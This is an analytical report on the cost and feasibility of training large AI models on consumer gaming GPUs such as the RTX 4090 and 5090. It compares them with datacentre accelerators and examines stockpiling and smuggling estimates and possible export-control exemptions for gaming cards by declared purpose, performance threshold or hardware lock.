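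A much larger training run over the internet appears, from its published requirements, to have used no gaming cards. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 18 times as much computing as Pluralis-8B. The model's scores were similar to those of Meta's Llama 2 70B. Anyone could join over an ordinary internet connection, but the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight B200s. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the training method, gives a maximum of 20 participants at a time. With eight B200s each, 20 participants would have 160, which match the peak BF16 speed of about 1,700 RTX 5090s.

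Covenant-72B needed accelerators more for their memory than for their speed. Each participant trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps before exchanging heavily compressed updates. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, one copy takes about 1.15 TB, while a server with eight RTX 4090s has 192 GB of video memory. A participant with gaming cards would need about 36 RTX 5090s to hold the copy, not counting activations, or would have to keep most of it in host memory.

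## What a large fleet of gaming cards would cost and could train

When gaming cards sold near their launch prices, they were a cheap way to train models. By autumn 2026 an RTX 5090 cost so much that an H100 or H200 offered more BF16 arithmetic for the money. The gaming card also needs nearly four times as much electricity for the same arithmetic. In theory, about 6,000 RTX 5090s could repeat a GPT-4-class training run in 100 days. A million of them would match the computing power of about 212,000 H100s, roughly 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

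### RTX 4090s against A100s

The MEPipe tests give the best cost comparison because they use measured training speeds. Sun and colleagues priced a server with eight RTX 4090s at $30,000 and one with eight A100s at $150,000, typical prices in October 2024. Their 64 RTX 4090s cost $240,000. The 32 A100s, which trained at about the same speed, cost $600,000, or 2.5 times as much. Adjusted for the small differences in speed, the ratio ranges from 2.4 for a model with 34 billion parameters to 2.6 for one with 13 billion.

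The A100 was an old chip by 2024, so the H100 is a fairer comparison. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the RTX 4090 servers cost $32 for each TFLOP/s they delivered and the A100 servers cost $85. If eight H100s cost $30,000 each and the rest of their server another $100,000, the H100 server would cost $61 per delivered TFLOP/s at 70 per cent utilisation and $86 at 50 per cent. The RTX 4090 would still have been 1.9 to 2.7 times as cost-effective, so its advantage did not depend on the A100's age.

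It depended on cheap cards, though. A server cost $30,000, or $3,750 for each RTX 4090 and its share of the other parts. By October 2026, a single RTX 5090 cost more than twice that.

### Owned RTX 5090s against rented H200s

Luo and colleagues similarly claim that the RTX 5090 offers about 2.7 times as much computing per dollar as an H200. They price the RTX 5090 at $0.31 an hour and the H200 at $4.00, so at peak BF16 speed a dollar buys 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations on the RTX 5090 and 0.89 × 10¹⁸ on the H200.

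But these prices measure different things. The $4.00 is what a public rental platform charged in August 2026, including the owner's profit. The $0.31 is the Tsinghua team's own cost for hardware and electricity, spread over five years of continuous use.

The comparison between the RTX 5090 and the H200 changes if the buyer owns the cards. An eight-card RTX 5090 server costs the team about $1,763 a month, or $13,200 per card over five years. That is far more than the cost of a card and its electricity, so it evidently includes the rest of the server. An H200 has 4.7 times the BF16 speed of an RTX 5090, so it would be the better buy if its five-year cost, including its share of a server, stayed below about $62,000.

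It probably would. IFP reports that sellers offered H200s to China at $27,000 each and that US online prices were around $30,000 to $34,000. The table assumes $27,000 to $34,000 per H200, $100,000 for the rest of an eight-card server, and 10 kilowatts of power at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

| | RTX 5090, per hour | H200, per hour | More BF16 arithmetic per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 owned, H200 rented | $0.31 | $4.00 | RTX 5090, by 2.7 times |
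| Both owned | $0.31 | $1.04 to $1.20 | H200, by 1.2 to 1.4 times |

Those are peak speeds, and Puro-2B ran at about 63 per cent utilisation overall. If a similar run on H200s reached only 50 per cent, the two runs would cost about the same. At the prices the Tsinghua team paid, owning one chip rather than the other therefore gives no large cost advantage.

A laboratory that rents can still save money with gaming cards. Per unit of peak BF16 compute, an RTX 5090 is cheaper to rent than an H200 at $4.00 an hour if it costs less than $0.85 an hour, and the team found private rental prices well below that. H200 rentals are expensive compared with the hardware. At $4.00 an hour, the rent from a fully booked H200 covers its $27,000 cost in just over nine months. A small laboratory that cannot buy H200s has to pay that margin, but a government or large company building its own fleet does not.

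The team's figure of $6,900 for training Puro-2B also covers only the final run, not data preparation, trial runs, failed runs, evaluation or salaries. Most of these would cost about the same on any chip, so they matter more to the total budget than to the choice of hardware.

### Card prices and electricity

The next table shows how much the answer depends on the card's price. It divides each price by peak BF16 speed with FP32 accumulation, then adds five years of electricity at maximum power and $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

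| Card and price | Purchase, per TFLOP/s | Electricity, per TFLOP/s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 at $1,599 (launch) | $9.70 | $11.90 | $21.60 |
| RTX 5090 at $1,999 (launch) | $9.50 | $12.00 | $21.60 |
| RTX 5090 at $5,000 (September 2026) | $23.90 | $12.00 | $35.90 |
| RTX 5090 at $8,500 (October 2026) | $40.60 | $12.00 | $52.60 |
| RTX PRO 6000 at $8,500 (launch) | $16.90 | $5.20 | $22.10 |
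| RTX PRO 6000 at $16,000 (September 2026) | $31.80 | $5.20 | $37.00 |
| H200 at $27,000 | $27.30 | $3.10 | $30.40 |
| H100 at $30,000 | $30.30 | $3.10 | $33.40 |

At launch, an RTX 5090 cost less than the electricity it would use in five years, so leaving electricity out of the comparison strongly favors gaming cards. With electricity included, the RTX 5090 keeps its advantage over a $30,000 H100 only if it costs less than about $4,500, rather than $6,350. By September 2026, even the cheapest RTX 5090s in the United States cost more than $4,500.

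At launch prices, the RTX PRO 6000 cost almost the same per TFLOP/s over five years as the RTX 5090. NVIDIA's half-speed limit on the RTX 5090 had already removed most of the financial reason to train on it, at least for buyers who could afford the professional card and legally obtain it.

Training in 4-bit arithmetic could make the RTX 5090 good value again. Its FP4 speed of 1,676 TFLOP/s is 85 per cent of the H100's FP8 speed, and neither the H100 nor the H200 supports FP4. If developers could do most of their training in FP4 without losing accuracy, even an $8,500 RTX 5090 would offer three times as much arithmetic per dollar of purchase price as an H100. Luo and colleagues list FP4 among the card's attractions because export policy and cost had put NVIDIA's newer accelerators, which also support FP4, out of their reach.

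### The 24-year break-even

Sun and colleagues found that electricity costs hardly mattered. Two RTX 4090s draw up to 900 watts and do the work of one 400-watt A100. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the researchers calculated that it would take about 24 years for lower electricity bills to offset the A100 cluster's higher price.

Their published figures give a slightly longer break-even period of almost 26 years. The 64 RTX 4090s draw up to 16 kilowatts more than the 32 A100s, which adds about $14,000 a year in electricity costs, while the A100 servers cost $360,000 more to buy.

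This calculation includes only the cards. The gaming cluster also has twice as many servers, each with processors, memory and fans, and all the equipment needs cooling. If each extra server draws 1.5 kilowatts, excluding its cards, and cooling adds 30 per cent, the yearly penalty rises to $25,000 and the break-even falls to about 14 years.

Building costs matter more than either. The gaming cluster has 22 kilowatts more equipment to house. If new datacentre space costs $10 million per megawatt, that adds $220,000 to the cluster's price and shortens the break-even to under six years. This assumption is unfavourable to the gaming cluster, because a building outlasts the cards and a laboratory with a spare room pays nothing extra. But a fleet of tens of thousands of cards would need new buildings and a large grid connection.

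The 24-year result also depends on the 2024 price gap. If gaming cards cost as much as accelerators of the same speed, the buyer has no initial saving to offset the electricity bill.

### How many cards a large run needs

In the second phase of Puro-2B, each of the 96 RTX 5090s sustained 192 TFLOP/s. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one card at that speed performs 1.66 × 10²¹ operations. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore take

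10²⁵ / (192 × 10¹² × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 6,000 cards.

The table extends this to larger runs. The power figures cover only the cards.

| Size of run | RTX 5090s for 100 days | Cost at $1,999 each | Cost at $8,500 each | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6,000 | $12 million | $51 million | 3.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 60,000 | $121 million | $512 million | 35 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 603,000 | $1.2 billion | $5.1 billion | 347 MW |

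*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the training compute of GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus at around 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the analysis, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2025.

The computing centre planned in Urumqi was to have 12,000 RTX 4090s. At the 116 TFLOP/s per card that Sun and colleagues measured, those cards could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, in theory enough to train a model in GPT-4's class.

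The frontier has since moved well beyond 10²⁶ operations. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* compares Colossus 2, a datacentre belonging to the American company xAI, with 280,000 H200s as of March 2026. At 40 per cent utilisation in BF16, that many H200s could perform almost 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. A fleet of 60,000 RTX 5090s would need 100 days to do what a datacentre of that size could do in about ten. Companies usually keep secret how much of such a datacentre they devote to one training run, so this compares capacity, not actual runs.

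### Why the real number would be higher

The figure of 6,000 cards assumes that a fleet sixty times the size of Tsinghua's would train a much larger model just as efficiently, which is optimistic for several reasons.

If a larger model had to be trained in BF16 throughout, rather than mostly in FP8 like Puro-2B, each card would deliver about 123 TFLOP/s at the same utilisation, and the run would need 9,400 cards.

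Memory limits how the fleet can divide the model. A developer could use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 24 trillion tokens. In BF16, the weights and gradients take 280 GB, so a pipeline of 12 RTX 5090s could hold them with about 8 GB per card left for everything else. A fleet of 6,000 cards would have 500 such pipelines. With 2,000 sequences per step, each pipeline would get four, and by the simple formula its cards would be idle 73 per cent of the time. Cutting each sequence into 16 slices, as MEPipe can, would reduce that to 15 per cent.

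The cards would also have to combine their gradients. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, the arithmetic for each step would take about 6 seconds at 192 TFLOP/s per card. Each card would then send about 23 GB to the other pipelines. On a network like Tsinghua's, where eight cards share 50 GB/s in each direction, sending this would take 3.7 seconds. Software can overlap part of the exchange with the arithmetic, and a better network would shorten it, but the engineering and the network would both add to the cost.

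The problem is much worse at 60,000 cards. With the same model and batch, the arithmetic would take 0.6 seconds, but the gradient exchange would still take 3.7 seconds. The developer would have to train a larger model, use a much larger batch, or let the pipelines exchange gradients less often. Each of these options would use more memory or make learning less efficient.

Larger fleets are also interrupted by failures more often. Even if RTX 5090s were as reliable as the H100s that trained Llama 3 405B, a fleet of 60,000 would be interrupted about every 51 minutes. If each recovery took five minutes, a tenth of the run would be wasted. At the failure rate Sun and colleagues assumed for A100s, interruptions would come every 12 minutes and waste over 40 per cent of the run.

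These losses look manageable for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10,000 cards would be a safer estimate than 6,000. There is no good basis for estimating the number of cards needed for 10²⁶ FLOP, because the fleet would have to be more than 600 times larger than in any published run on gaming cards in one place.

### A million cards in H100-equivalents

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. In BF16 with FP32 accumulation, an RTX 5090 runs at 209.5 teraFLOPS and an H100 at 989.5. By this measure, an RTX 5090 is 0.212 H100-equivalents, and a million of them are 212,000.

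Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed instead of BF16 to estimate the world's computing power. The RTX 5090's speed relative to the H100's is the same in either format with FP32 accumulation. Using the RTX 5090's faster 8-bit mode, which accumulates in 16 bits, would put a million cards at about 424,000 H100-equivalents, but that would overstate their value for training.

The table compares a million cards with other stocks of computing power. The figures for China and the world follow from Epoch AI's statement that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

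| | H100-equivalents | Number of RTX 5090s with the same BF16 speed |
|---|---|---|
| One million RTX 5090s | 212,000 | 1 million |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (median estimate) | 660,000 | 3.1 million |
| H200s that US rules could allow into China | 890,000 | 4.2 million |
| All AI chips in China, end of 2025 | About 2 million | About 9 million |
| All AI chips in the world, end of 2025 | About 22 million | About 100 million |

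A million RTX 5090s would increase China's computing power by about a tenth, which would not bring it close to the United States. That is still a useful amount for one laboratory, and the cards could run finished models as well as train new ones.

The smuggling figure is uncertain, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached it by averaging two estimates:

- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it for smuggling that nobody detected. The median result was 530,000.
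- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers by the likely number of chips each one sold, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median result was 700,000.

The first estimate depends most on the assumption that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of the smuggling. Epoch AI based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. The second estimate doesn't use the detection rate and came out fairly close, which is reassuring.

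Gaming cards matter little to large smugglers because they can smuggle much more powerful chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, which equal 480,000 H100s in computing power because about half are from the B200's generation. Smugglers would have had to move 2.3 million RTX 5090s to deliver the same BF16 speed.

### How many high-end gaming cards there are

NVIDIA does not say how many RTX 4090s or RTX 5090s it has sold, so nobody outside the company knows whether a buyer could get a million. At the launch price, a million RTX 5090s would have cost $2 billion, or 18 per cent of the roughly $11.4 billion in gaming revenue NVIDIA reported for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. NVIDIA could therefore plausibly sell that many in a year, but one buyer who wanted them all would take most of the supply and push up the price.

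*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on hardware that could enforce agreements about AI chips, argues that there are probably too few consumer GPUs for a large stockpile, and notes that major companies do not exploit the cards' cost advantage for legal and practical reasons. The claim about supply holds for a state that wants to match the frontier, since 280,000 H200s equal 1.3 million RTX 5090s. It is much weaker for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would need at most a few per cent of a million cards.

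The supply may also be shrinking. If NVIDIA has stopped making the RTX 5090, as the trade press reported, a stockpiler would have to buy used cards from gamers and datacentres until a successor arrives.

### The 2024 stockpiling forecast

The most detailed attempt to forecast a stockpile is the 2024 study by IAPS. It asked how many high-end gaming cards Chinese buyers could collect by 2035 if they tried to get as many as possible, in three scenarios:

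- **Baseline.** A Chinese stockpiler imports cards legally but holds back enough to avoid provoking stricter export controls. IAPS considered this likely if the United States largely succeeded in limiting China's own chipmaking and did not change its policy on gaming cards.
- **Massive investment.** The stockpiler spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible, because BIS would probably respond, and treated it as an upper limit.
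- **Improved enforcement.** The stockpiler has less access to legal cards and must buy some from smugglers.

IAPS simulated each scenario numerically. To judge how well the cards would work together, it reviewed technical papers and interviewed experts on distributed computing.

It concluded that a well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by roughly a factor of three. The stockpile would be enough to repeat GPT-4's training quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computing as IAPS then expected GPT-5 to use, but it would not keep up with the most advanced models.

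The forecast's technical predictions have held up well. IAPS expected that substantial engineering could overcome the problems with drivers, cooling and card size. The Tsinghua team and the Chinese workshops have since done much of that work, though the team has shown it only for about a hundred cards. Repeating GPT-4's training also looks feasible with several thousand RTX 5090s. IAPS expected memory bandwidth to be one of the main reasons for slower training, but in later tests the main causes appear to be NVIDIA's half-speed limit and, in larger clusters, communication.

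The RTX 5090 no longer has the cost advantage that IAPS described for high-end gaming cards. IAPS wrote that these cards cost less than a tenth as much as accelerators and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. The RTX 5090 met both descriptions at launch, though it only narrowly met the second. At $8,500, it now costs more than a quarter as much as a $30,000 H100 and offers about three-quarters as much BF16 speed per dollar.

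The alternatives to gaming cards have also improved. In 2024, the main reason for Chinese companies to stockpile gaming cards was that they could not legally import the best accelerators. The US rule of January 2026 allows BIS to license H200 exports to China, up to half the number sold to American customers. In its newer brief, IAPS estimates that this could allow about 890,000 H200s and similar chips, equivalent to 4.2 million RTX 5090s. The actual number depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many chips the Chinese government lets companies buy.

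(IAPS says that those imports would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected level for 2026. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, by which 890,000 H200s would add less than half to the stock China already had. IAPS may be counting only the chips that China would otherwise add in 2026.)

Smuggling has also supplied more computing power than the stockpile was likely to provide. Three million RTX 5090s would amount to 635,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. A ten-year stockpile would include faster cards from later generations, so this comparison slightly understates its computing power. But Chinese buyers probably got as much computing power from smuggled accelerators in two years as several million gaming cards would have given them.

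The forecast's other main assumption was that Chinese chips would perform about as well as high-end gaming cards. IAPS expected the stockpile to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own production. It concluded that Chinese companies would have little lasting reason to use gaming cards if domestic chip production grew and good software became available for those chips. The remaining customers would then be those who already own NVIDIA software and cards, or who need too few chips to interest a large supplier.

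## Ways to exempt gaming cards, tested on real cards

A cap, meaning an agreed or legal limit on AI computing power, could exempt gaming cards based on the purpose manufacturers sell them for, their performance, or a built-in lock that keeps them from working in large groups. A good exemption would cover the ordinary RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, but not the RTX PRO 6000 or an RTX 4090 that a workshop has rebuilt with 48 GB of memory for a server.

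A rule based on declared purpose tends to miss the rebuilt card. A memory threshold sorts all four cards correctly, but a workshop can buy an exempt card and add memory later. A lock inside the chip could keep working after the card is rebuilt, but none of the four cards has a suitable one, and programmers have defeated several of NVIDIA's earlier locks.

### The case for an exemption

There are too many gamers to regulate one by one. Even if NVIDIA earned an average of $500 per card, its gaming revenue of about $11.4 billion a year would mean about 23 million cards a year, and most of their owners will never train a model.

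The paperwork alone would take a lot of time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates that its standard export application takes 29.4 minutes to fill in. If a million RTX 5090 buyers each filled in a form of that length, they would spend 490,000 hours in total. BIS expected only about 3,000 notifications a year under its exception for fast gaming cards.

Each card also adds very little computing power. At the per-card speed the Tsinghua team sustained on 96 cards, a single RTX 5090 would need more than 1,600 years to do the 10²⁵ operations of a GPT-4-class training run.

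The argument is weaker if a cap is meant to cover small amounts of computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s. Inspectors who wanted to know how a few dozen AI chips were used would therefore also have to make sure that nobody was secretly assembling 100 gaming cards. That comparison matches the RTX 4090's speed with FP16 accumulation, but in ordinary training 100 RTX 4090s equal about 17 H100s, which makes the problem about half as large.

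*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that pooled gaming cards would be a major problem for inspectors, and that preventing pooling could threaten privacy. It predicts that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice any large attempt. That is plausible for 60,000 cards, which would draw 35 megawatts, but much less so for a cluster of about a hundred. Outsiders know about the cluster of that size at Tsinghua because the team published its work.

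Most proposals do not regulate gaming cards. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include a register of where AI chips are, but only one includes export controls on other chips. The draft Chip Security Act, a US bill about security features on AI chips, also explicitly excludes consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

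### Exemption by declared purpose

The simplest exemption covers every card that its maker did not design or market for datacentres. US export law already uses this test. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 pass easily, since NVIDIA sells them for games and forbids datacentre use in its driver licence.

The RTX PRO 6000 is harder to classify because NVIDIA sells a workstation version and a server version, both with the GB202 die. If the test applied to the die, the RTX 5090 would lose its exemption too, because it also has a GB202. If the test applied to each product, the workstation version could qualify for the exemption even though it trains 2.4 times as fast as an RTX 5090. BIS has in practice applied the test to the product, since it treated the RTX 4090 differently from the L40S even though both have an AD102 die.

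The test's main weakness is that it relies on the manufacturer's label, which doesn't reflect later changes to the card. To make the 48 GB RTX 4090, a workshop moves the die to a server board with twice the memory, but it is still a die that NVIDIA made for a gaming card.

A cap could partly fix this by treating whoever rebuilds a card as its manufacturer. The workshop plainly designs the 48 GB card for servers, so the card would lose its exemption. US export law could do little to enforce such a rule because the workshops are in China. An agreement that included China could enforce it if the Chinese government were willing to inspect the workshops. Blower cards sold directly by companies such as AFOX would also need a ruling on whether they are exempt, since gamers have little use for a cooler meant for tightly packed cards.

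*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, defines AI chips in a way that can include hardware designed for something else that works well for AI. According to its commentary, no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so the draft exempts small clusters instead of particular products.

### IAPS's advice to keep the label for now

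In its 2024 study, IAPS recommended that BIS keep the distinction between datacentre and consumer chips for now, but try to replace it with a technical definition eventually. IAPS argued that precise technical definitions are very hard to write in a way that chip designers cannot exploit, and it knew of no proposal that was good enough.

In its 2023 rule, BIS had already asked for comments on how to define more specifically which chips are "not designed or marketed" for datacentres, and on how to limit the controls to chips that raise concerns about large-scale AI training.

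IAPS did not think the label was enough by itself. It also advised BIS to:

- monitor how many gaming cards reach China and other countries of concern, and whether buyers use them for large AI workloads
- refuse the exception for fast gaming cards to organisations on US restricted lists, and to others closely associated with them
- refuse it for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads
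- require exporters to check their customers thoroughly before they can use the exception

It recommended that Congress make clear that BIS can and must restrict gaming cards that threaten national security, and raise the bureau's budget from $191 million to the $223 million BIS had requested for 2025. It also recommended that GPU makers void the warranties of gaming cards used in datacentres in countries of concern, refuse support to those users, avoid risky distributors, and make gaming cards technically more distinct from accelerators.

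The advice on warranties and support would hardly affect converted cards, whose owners have almost certainly lost the warranty already and can keep using an old driver. Customer checks are more useful, but they work only if the seller wants to obey the law.

Refusing the exception to cards that suit AI training would make the most difference. IAPS recommended this about eight months before the RTX 5090 came out, and the Tsinghua team has since trained a whole model on that card. This approach is in effect a performance test in which officials judge each card instead of applying a formula. NVIDIA would find it harder to design a card around their judgement, but would also be less sure what it could sell. The parties to an international agreement would have to agree on every new card.

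A declared-purpose test burdens ordinary users the least, because gamers don't have to do anything. But the customer checks that IAPS recommends can shift some of the burden to buyers. Micro Center has a no-export declaration for RTX 5090 buyers that, according to TweakTown, the law does not appear to require. This suggests that careful sellers may impose more paperwork than regulators do.

### Exemption by performance

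A cap could instead exempt every card below a certain speed, memory capacity or link speed. The next table applies four possible thresholds to the four cards. The first is the total processing performance (TPP) threshold in US law, which is 4,800. The second applies the same limit to BF16 training with FP32 accumulation, which works out to 300 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. The memory threshold is only an example, and the link speed threshold comes from the original 2022 rule.

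| Exempt if below | RTX 4090 | 48 GB RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| 300 TFLOP/s in BF16 training | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| 40 GB of memory | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Link speed of 600 GB/s | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

A link-speed threshold would exempt all four cards, because none has NVLink. It would also be easy to exploit. NVIDIA showed this with the A800 and H800, which *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes as basically identical to the originals. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says BIS dropped the link test because companies could get around it too easily.

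The 300 TFLOP/s threshold works better because it separates the RTX PRO 6000 from the gaming cards. But this depends on NVIDIA's half-speed limit on FP32 accumulation. Without the limit, an RTX 5090 would reach 419 TFLOP/s and lose its exemption. A regulator who used this threshold would be trusting that nobody could remove the limit after the sale.

Only the memory threshold gives the desired result for all four cards, but it has a serious gap. An RTX 4090 is sold with 24 GB, so a workshop can buy any number of exempt cards and add memory later. The parts for one conversion cost about $430 in 2025. Memory is also a poor measure of training ability, because LLMQ and RoundPipe can keep most of a model in the host computer's memory, and pipelines can spread the model across many cards.

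A cap could exempt only cards below both the speed and the memory thresholds. This would make it harder to disguise an accelerator as a gaming card, but a company could still design an AI chip with 299 TFLOP/s, 39 GB of memory and very fast links, and sell it in any quantity. Adding a link-speed threshold would stop that design.

### Designing to just below the line

Manufacturers have good reason to make cards that only just qualify. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 D is 2 per cent below the US performance threshold and the RTX 5090 D is 1 per cent below it. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned in 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off so that it could still do AI, she would "control it the very next day", as PC Gamer's *US gov fires a warning shot at Nvidia* reported. The RTX 4090 D nevertheless stayed exempt after BIS clarified its rules in 2024.

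The rule may still be working when a manufacturer sells a card just below the threshold, because the regulator chose that threshold and the card is slower than the one the manufacturer would otherwise have sold. The RTX 4090 D, for example, should train 11 per cent more slowly than the RTX 4090.

But a buyer can make up for that with about 12 per cent more cards, because a performance threshold limits the speed of each card and not how many cards a buyer can use. With a limit of 300 TFLOP/s, matching the peak speed of 1,000 H100s would take about 3,300 exempt cards. That would add to the cost of electricity, networking and repairs, but a large company could afford it.

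Gaming cards also get faster, so a fixed threshold catches more of them over time. NVIDIA's top gaming card had a TPP of about 2,270 in 2020, 5,285 in 2022 and 6,704 in 2025. When BIS wanted to restrict slower datacentre chips in 2023, it lowered the threshold to 1,600 for datacentre chips only. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that lowering it for all chips would also have caught gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. A threshold of 1,600 for all chips would have covered even the RTX 3090, which was then three years old.

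The 300 TFLOP/s threshold would eventually have the same problem. The RTX 5090 is 27 per cent faster than the RTX 4090 in BF16 training. If each of the next two generations improves as much, their top gaming cards will reach about 266 and 337 TFLOP/s, and the second would no longer be exempt.

Regulators could raise the threshold as accelerators improve. Setting it at a quarter of the B200's speed, about 560 TFLOP/s, would exempt all gaming cards for years, but it would also exempt the RTX PRO 6000 and the A100. This matters less if the cap is meant to preserve a lead over other countries, because slower chips become less important as the best ones improve. If the cap is meant to stop anyone from training a model with a particular amount of computing, exempt cards become a bigger problem as they get faster.

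Gamers lose fairly little from a threshold as long as manufacturers make cards to fit it. The RTX 5090 D V2, which NVIDIA built for China, is only about 5 per cent slower than the RTX 5090 in games at high resolutions. The first RTX 5090 D was no slower than the RTX 5090 in games. People who edit video, render 3D scenes or run language models at home would lose more, especially from a limit on memory.

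### Exemption by technical lock

The third approach exempts a fast card if its maker built it so that it cannot join a large cluster. BIS raised the idea in October 2023, when it asked for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train powerful models. It was willing to exempt chips with such a feature from its controls.

BIS gave the example of a group of up to 256 accelerators that could exchange data quickly with each other, but the group as a whole could send or receive no more than 1 GB/s. In January 2024 the American research organisation RAND took up the request in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, which calls such a group a "fixed set".

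One version of a fixed set would work like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip, in a part of the silicon that resists tampering.
2. When two chips connect, each uses its key to produce a cryptographic signature, which proves its identity without revealing the key.
3. A chip opens a fast connection only to members of its own set. It limits all other traffic to the permitted speed.

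A set of 256 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation could perform about 9 × 10²³ operations in 100 days. That is a little more than the estimated training compute of Llama 3 8B, but less than a tenth of the compute for a GPT-4-class run.

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the same mechanism "bandwidth bottlenecking". In its version, the exporter could update the limits as training methods change. CNAS suggests putting a tamper-resistant form on gaming cards, so that companies could export them freely for games while governments still controlled chips for large training runs. An earlier CNAS report (2024) argued that such mechanisms belong mainly on datacentre chips, though limited ones on gaming cards might be useful if governments later decided to control those cards.

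NVIDIA might even want the lock, since a gaming card that could not work in a cluster would protect sales of its professional cards. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that hardware features could also let companies enforce their own terms of service, and gives NVIDIA's separation of gaming and datacentre products as an example.

### What a lock would have to block on a gaming card

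A gamer normally needs only one card, so each gaming card could be a set of its own. But blocking direct transfers between cards would achieve little. NVIDIA's standard driver already blocks them on the RTX 4090, and LLMQ still trains efficiently on four of these cards by sending the data through the host computer. An effective lock would have to limit all the traffic between the card and the host.

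Games need that connection mostly to send textures and other data from the computer to the card, since the finished picture leaves through the display cable. Filling an RTX 5090's memory takes half a second at PCIe's full rated speed, but would take 32 seconds at 1 GB/s. A limit on outgoing data would therefore bother gamers much less than a limit on incoming data. BIS's example requires a limit in only one direction, so limiting only outgoing data would satisfy it.

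The limit would have to be much lower than 1 GB/s to prevent ordinary cluster training. In the second phase of Puro-2B, a card in the middle of a pipeline had to send about 2.1 GB of activations and their gradients per step, plus about 1.9 GB to combine weight gradients with the other copies of the model (assuming 2 bytes per number). Sending this data at 1 GB/s would take about 4 seconds. Each training step took 4.1 seconds, so the limit would at most have doubled the length of the run. At 100 MB/s, sending the data would take 40 seconds, and the run would have been about ten times as long.

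Even a 100 MB/s limit would not reliably prevent training. Pluralis trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over home internet connections of about 25 MB/s. The Covenant-72B run shows that fast chips can train a large model together over the ordinary internet, so slow connections between fixed sets would not necessarily stop a determined developer either. Slow connections would still make training less efficient and rule out most existing software.

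A low limit would also cause problems for some ordinary users. In many gaming laptops, the picture passes through the main processor's graphics circuits before reaching the screen. An uncompressed 4K picture at 120 frames per second needs about 4 GB/s, so these laptops would need an exception or a different design. Artists and scientists often have to copy large results back from the card. Even training on a single card could slow down, because a program that keeps gradients in host memory has to send 14 GB per step for a 7-billion-parameter model.

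### How long NVIDIA's earlier locks held

In 2021 NVIDIA introduced a lock on gaming cards because cryptocurrency miners were buying so many that gamers could not get them. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* describes how the Lite Hash Rate limiter detected the calculations used to mine Ethereum and slowed the card down. The limiter first appeared on the RTX 3060, and NVIDIA later added it to other gaming cards. It combined hardware and software and was supposed to be impossible to defeat.

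By August 2021, about six months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, mining software could recover up to 70 per cent of a card's normal mining speed, according to Wccftech. A later version recovered full speed. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* says that the complete bypass took a full year, and that NVIDIA made a mistake with the limiter during that year.

NVIDIA removed the lock in October 2022, about a month after Ethereum stopped using GPUs for mining, which left the lock with little purpose. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that the new driver doubled one owner's mining speed.

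The limiter was one of several restrictions NVIDIA has put on gaming cards, and these restrictions have lasted very different lengths of time.

| Restriction | Effect | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| Mining limiter, from the RTX 3060 | Halved Ethereum mining speed | Partly defeated in about six months, fully in about a year |
| Peer-to-peer block on the RTX 4090 | Stopped direct transfers between cards | About 20 months |
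| Half-speed FP32 accumulation, from the RTX 3090 | Halves BF16 training speed | No public report of removal after six years |

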